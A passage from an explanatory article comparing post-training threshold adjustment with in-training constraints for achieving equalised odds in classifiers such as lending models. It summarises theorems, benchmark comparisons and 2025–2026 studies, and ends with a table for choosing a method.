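- accepts a random one in 36 of the applicants in group B whom the model rejects, about 23 people, of whom 2 would repay

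The error rate rises from 0.135 to 0.186, and nearly all of the change in TPR comes from group A. With a tolerance of 0.05 on both rates, the lender would refuse a random 19% of the applicants accepted in group A and keep all decisions for group B unchanged, which would give an error rate of 0.168. Adjusting the underlying scores would usually raise the error rate less, because the lender could refuse the weakest applicants instead of random ones.

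Hardt and colleagues prove that adjustment works well when the score is close to the true probability of repaying. For each combination of group and label, the share of people above a given cut-off may differ between the lender's score and the true probabilities. Let d be the largest such difference over all cut-offs and all four combinations. The adjusted classifier's error rate is then at most 2√2 × d above that of the best classifier meeting the criterion. If d is 0.02, the excess is at most 0.057. Hardt and colleagues still recommend looking for better features and more data first, and adjusting only when neither is an option.

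### When adjustment fails badly

Bechavod and Ligett's example, in which adjustment raises the error rate to 50%, comes from a family of examples that Woodworth and colleagues constructed. In a more extreme case from that family, half of all applicants would repay, the applicant's group matches the true label 99% of the time, and another yes-or-no feature matches it 98% of the time. Adjusting a classifier that uses only the group again gives an error rate of 50%, whereas a classifier that uses only the other feature satisfies equalised odds with an error rate of 2%.

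This does not contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, because the theorem relies on probabilities that the classifier did not retain. In the group that mostly repays, the true probability is above 0.99 for applicants with the favourable value of the feature and 0.67 for the others. In the other group, the corresponding probabilities are 0.33 and close to zero. Cut-offs of 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second therefore separate applicants exactly by the feature, and adjustment achieves the error rate of 2%. A developer who plans to adjust a model should train it to predict probabilities, for example with the logistic loss, and keep the scores.

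That advice works only if the model is also flexible enough to represent the probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues show that if a linear model can use only one feature, training selects group membership even with squared error, and adjustment again produces a constant prediction. They conclude that, in general, a developer has to take equalised odds into account during training.

Woodworth and colleagues prove that, if a certain learning problem is as intractable as researchers believe, no efficient method can always find a classifier that performs nearly as well as the best linear classifier that satisfies equalised odds. This holds even if the method may leave gaps of up to 1/8 between the groups' error rates and return a randomised classifier of any form. The proof constructs data in which one group consists of only two kinds of people, so that matching the groups' error rates forces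 the classifier to predict accurately in the other group. An efficient method for fair training would therefore also solve the learning problem.

The theorem assumes that certain random logical formulas are hard to refute, and it concerns the worst possible data. It explains why practical methods use surrogates or give up guarantees, but it doesn't predict failure on ordinary loan records.

Woodworth and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion that is easy to enforce. It requires only that the covariance between score and group be no larger than the labels explain. For linear models trained on squared error, correcting the best unconstrained model after training is as good as imposing this criterion during training. The disadvantage of correcting a model after training therefore depends on the criterion as well as on the model.

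### Training first and adjusting afterwards

A developer can also constrain training and then adjust the trained model's decisions. Woodworth and colleagues train under an approximate constraint on half of the data and use the other half for the adjustment. If training leaves a gap of α in the wider population, removing it by adjustment adds at most α to the error rate, so removing a gap of 0.05 lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points. The limit on the final gap depends on the amount of data, not the model's complexity, whereas the gap after training alone can grow with complexity.

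Combining training constraints with later adjustment has worked less well in practice than in theory. Zhang and colleagues trained models on ACSIncome and Brazilian school-exam data until the equalised-odds gap fell below a set level between 0.10 and 0.20, then adjusted them. The results generally fell between those of training constraints alone and adjustment alone. The theory supports using adjustment for a small remaining gap, but these experiments give no reason to expect that doing so will improve accuracy.

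### The large comparison that favours adjustment

Cruz and Hardt tested the common belief that methods built into training outperform adjustment after training. They trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios, using five census tasks and a survey of medical spending, with data sets of 49,000 to 2.3 million rows. In each scenario they compared 20 combinations of algorithms, testing 50 randomly chosen configurations of each. The training methods included the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues and FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting with decision trees.

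Cruz and Hardt argue that researchers made two mistakes in earlier comparisons. They required exact equality from adjustment while allowing other methods a gap, and they compared methods built on models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt fix the first mistake by extending adjustment to any tolerance. Each group gets its own point under its ROC curve, and the points may differ by at most the tolerance in either the true positive or the false positive rate. A linear programme finds the combination of points with the lowest expected loss.

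"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" compares models that meet a constraint to different degrees by "unprocessing" the constrained model, which means resetting its cut-offs by group to maximise accuracy. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.83 and a gap between groups of 0.20, and a constrained one has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.04. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 0.82, the ordinary model has the better underlying scores, and adjusting its cut-offs to reach a gap of 0.04 should give an accuracy above 0.80.

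In every scenario, Cruz and Hardt took the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted it to a range of tolerances. At every tolerance, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other models on the test data, within the 95% confidence intervals. Adjustment was also fast, whereas training gradient boosting with the reductions approach took about ten times as long as training it without a constraint.

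This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because it covers many models and compares them at equal gaps. Its support for ordinary training is somewhat qualified, because in three of the five main census tasks the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may simply benefit from more computing time. The results support adjusting the best available scores, whatever method produced them.

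The study covers only tabular data, where gradient boosting probably comes close to the true probabilities. It leaves out images and text, and it doesn't test most of the penalties and multipliers that developers use with neural networks.

### Two objections to adjustment

The most serious objection to adjusting cut-offs after training is that it requires knowing each person's group at the time of prediction, and American lenders and employers generally may not use that information to set cut-offs. A model trained under a constraint can make predictions without it.

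Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, offer a partial answer. Their adjustment can replace group membership with the estimated probability that a person with given features belongs to each combination of group and label. They prove finite-sample guarantees that depend on how accurate those estimates are. But the lender then needs a second model to estimate race from the application, which may be no easier to defend than asking applicants their race.

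The other objection is that adjusting a classifier to satisfy equalised odds may require making some decisions at random, as may the reductions approach. Allowing some difference in error rates between groups can remove that need. In one example by Cruz and Hardt, exact equality required random decisions but a tolerance of 0.05 did not.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent results point in both directions. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares a new training penalty with the adjustment of Hardt and colleagues on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute:

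| | Accuracy | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | 83.3% ± 0.5 | 2.3 points ± 1.0 |
| Threshold adjustment | 80.3% ± 0.8 | 2.1 points ± 1.4 |

The gaps are nearly equal, so the penalty's better result did not come from reducing the gap less. But the adjusted model also ranked people less well, with an AUC of 84.4% against 90.2%, so the two methods may not have started from equally good scores. Unprocessing would settle this. The comparison also comes from the paper that introduced the penalty.

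*Where to Intervene?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for models trained on synthetic data generated under differential privacy, which protects the people in the original records. Methods applied after training gave the largest and most reliable reductions in the gaps between groups. Equalised-odds adjustment was stable across privacy levels, but a variant designed to preserve calibration was erratic. This is a special setting because noise in synthetic data can distort a constraint imposed in training.

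The benchmark by Han and colleagues covers only training methods, so it cannot settle the question. HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between prediction and group, performed best overall but did less well on images. They based that ranking on demographic parity, so it may not hold when fairness is measured by error rates.

Adjustment works with systems already in use, an advantage that accuracy figures don't measure. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates it in eight settings because developers can apply it to any classifier in production.

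### Choosing a method

A developer who may use the group at prediction should start with adjustment, because it is cheap and sets a standard that a constrained model has to beat. The other choices depend on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Method to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular data, good scores, and the group available at prediction | Threshold adjustment | Cruz and Hardt: no other method beat it in 11 scenarios |
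| The group unavailable at prediction | A penalty tuned against the true gap | Song and colleagues: a linear penalty removed most of the TPR gap on credit data, with age used only in training |
| Several groups, each with a required minimum TPR | Multipliers updated with the true rates | Cotter and colleagues: the two lowest groups on Adult came close to the required minimum with no loss of accuracy |
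| A flexible model that overfits the constraint | Multipliers updated on separate data | Cotter and colleagues: the violation on COMPAS nearly disappeared, but errors rose |
| A neural network on which other optimisers are unstable | Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | Kliachkin and colleagues: the best equalised-odds measure of six methods, under a constraint on losses |
| A model that relies mainly on the group and outputs only decisions | Retraining, with a constraint or to predict probabilities | Woodworth and colleagues: adjustment can give 50% errors where 2% is possible |
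| A tolerance that may change after deployment | Threshold adjustment | Sakata and Fukuchi: new cut-offs require no retraining, tested for demographic parity |
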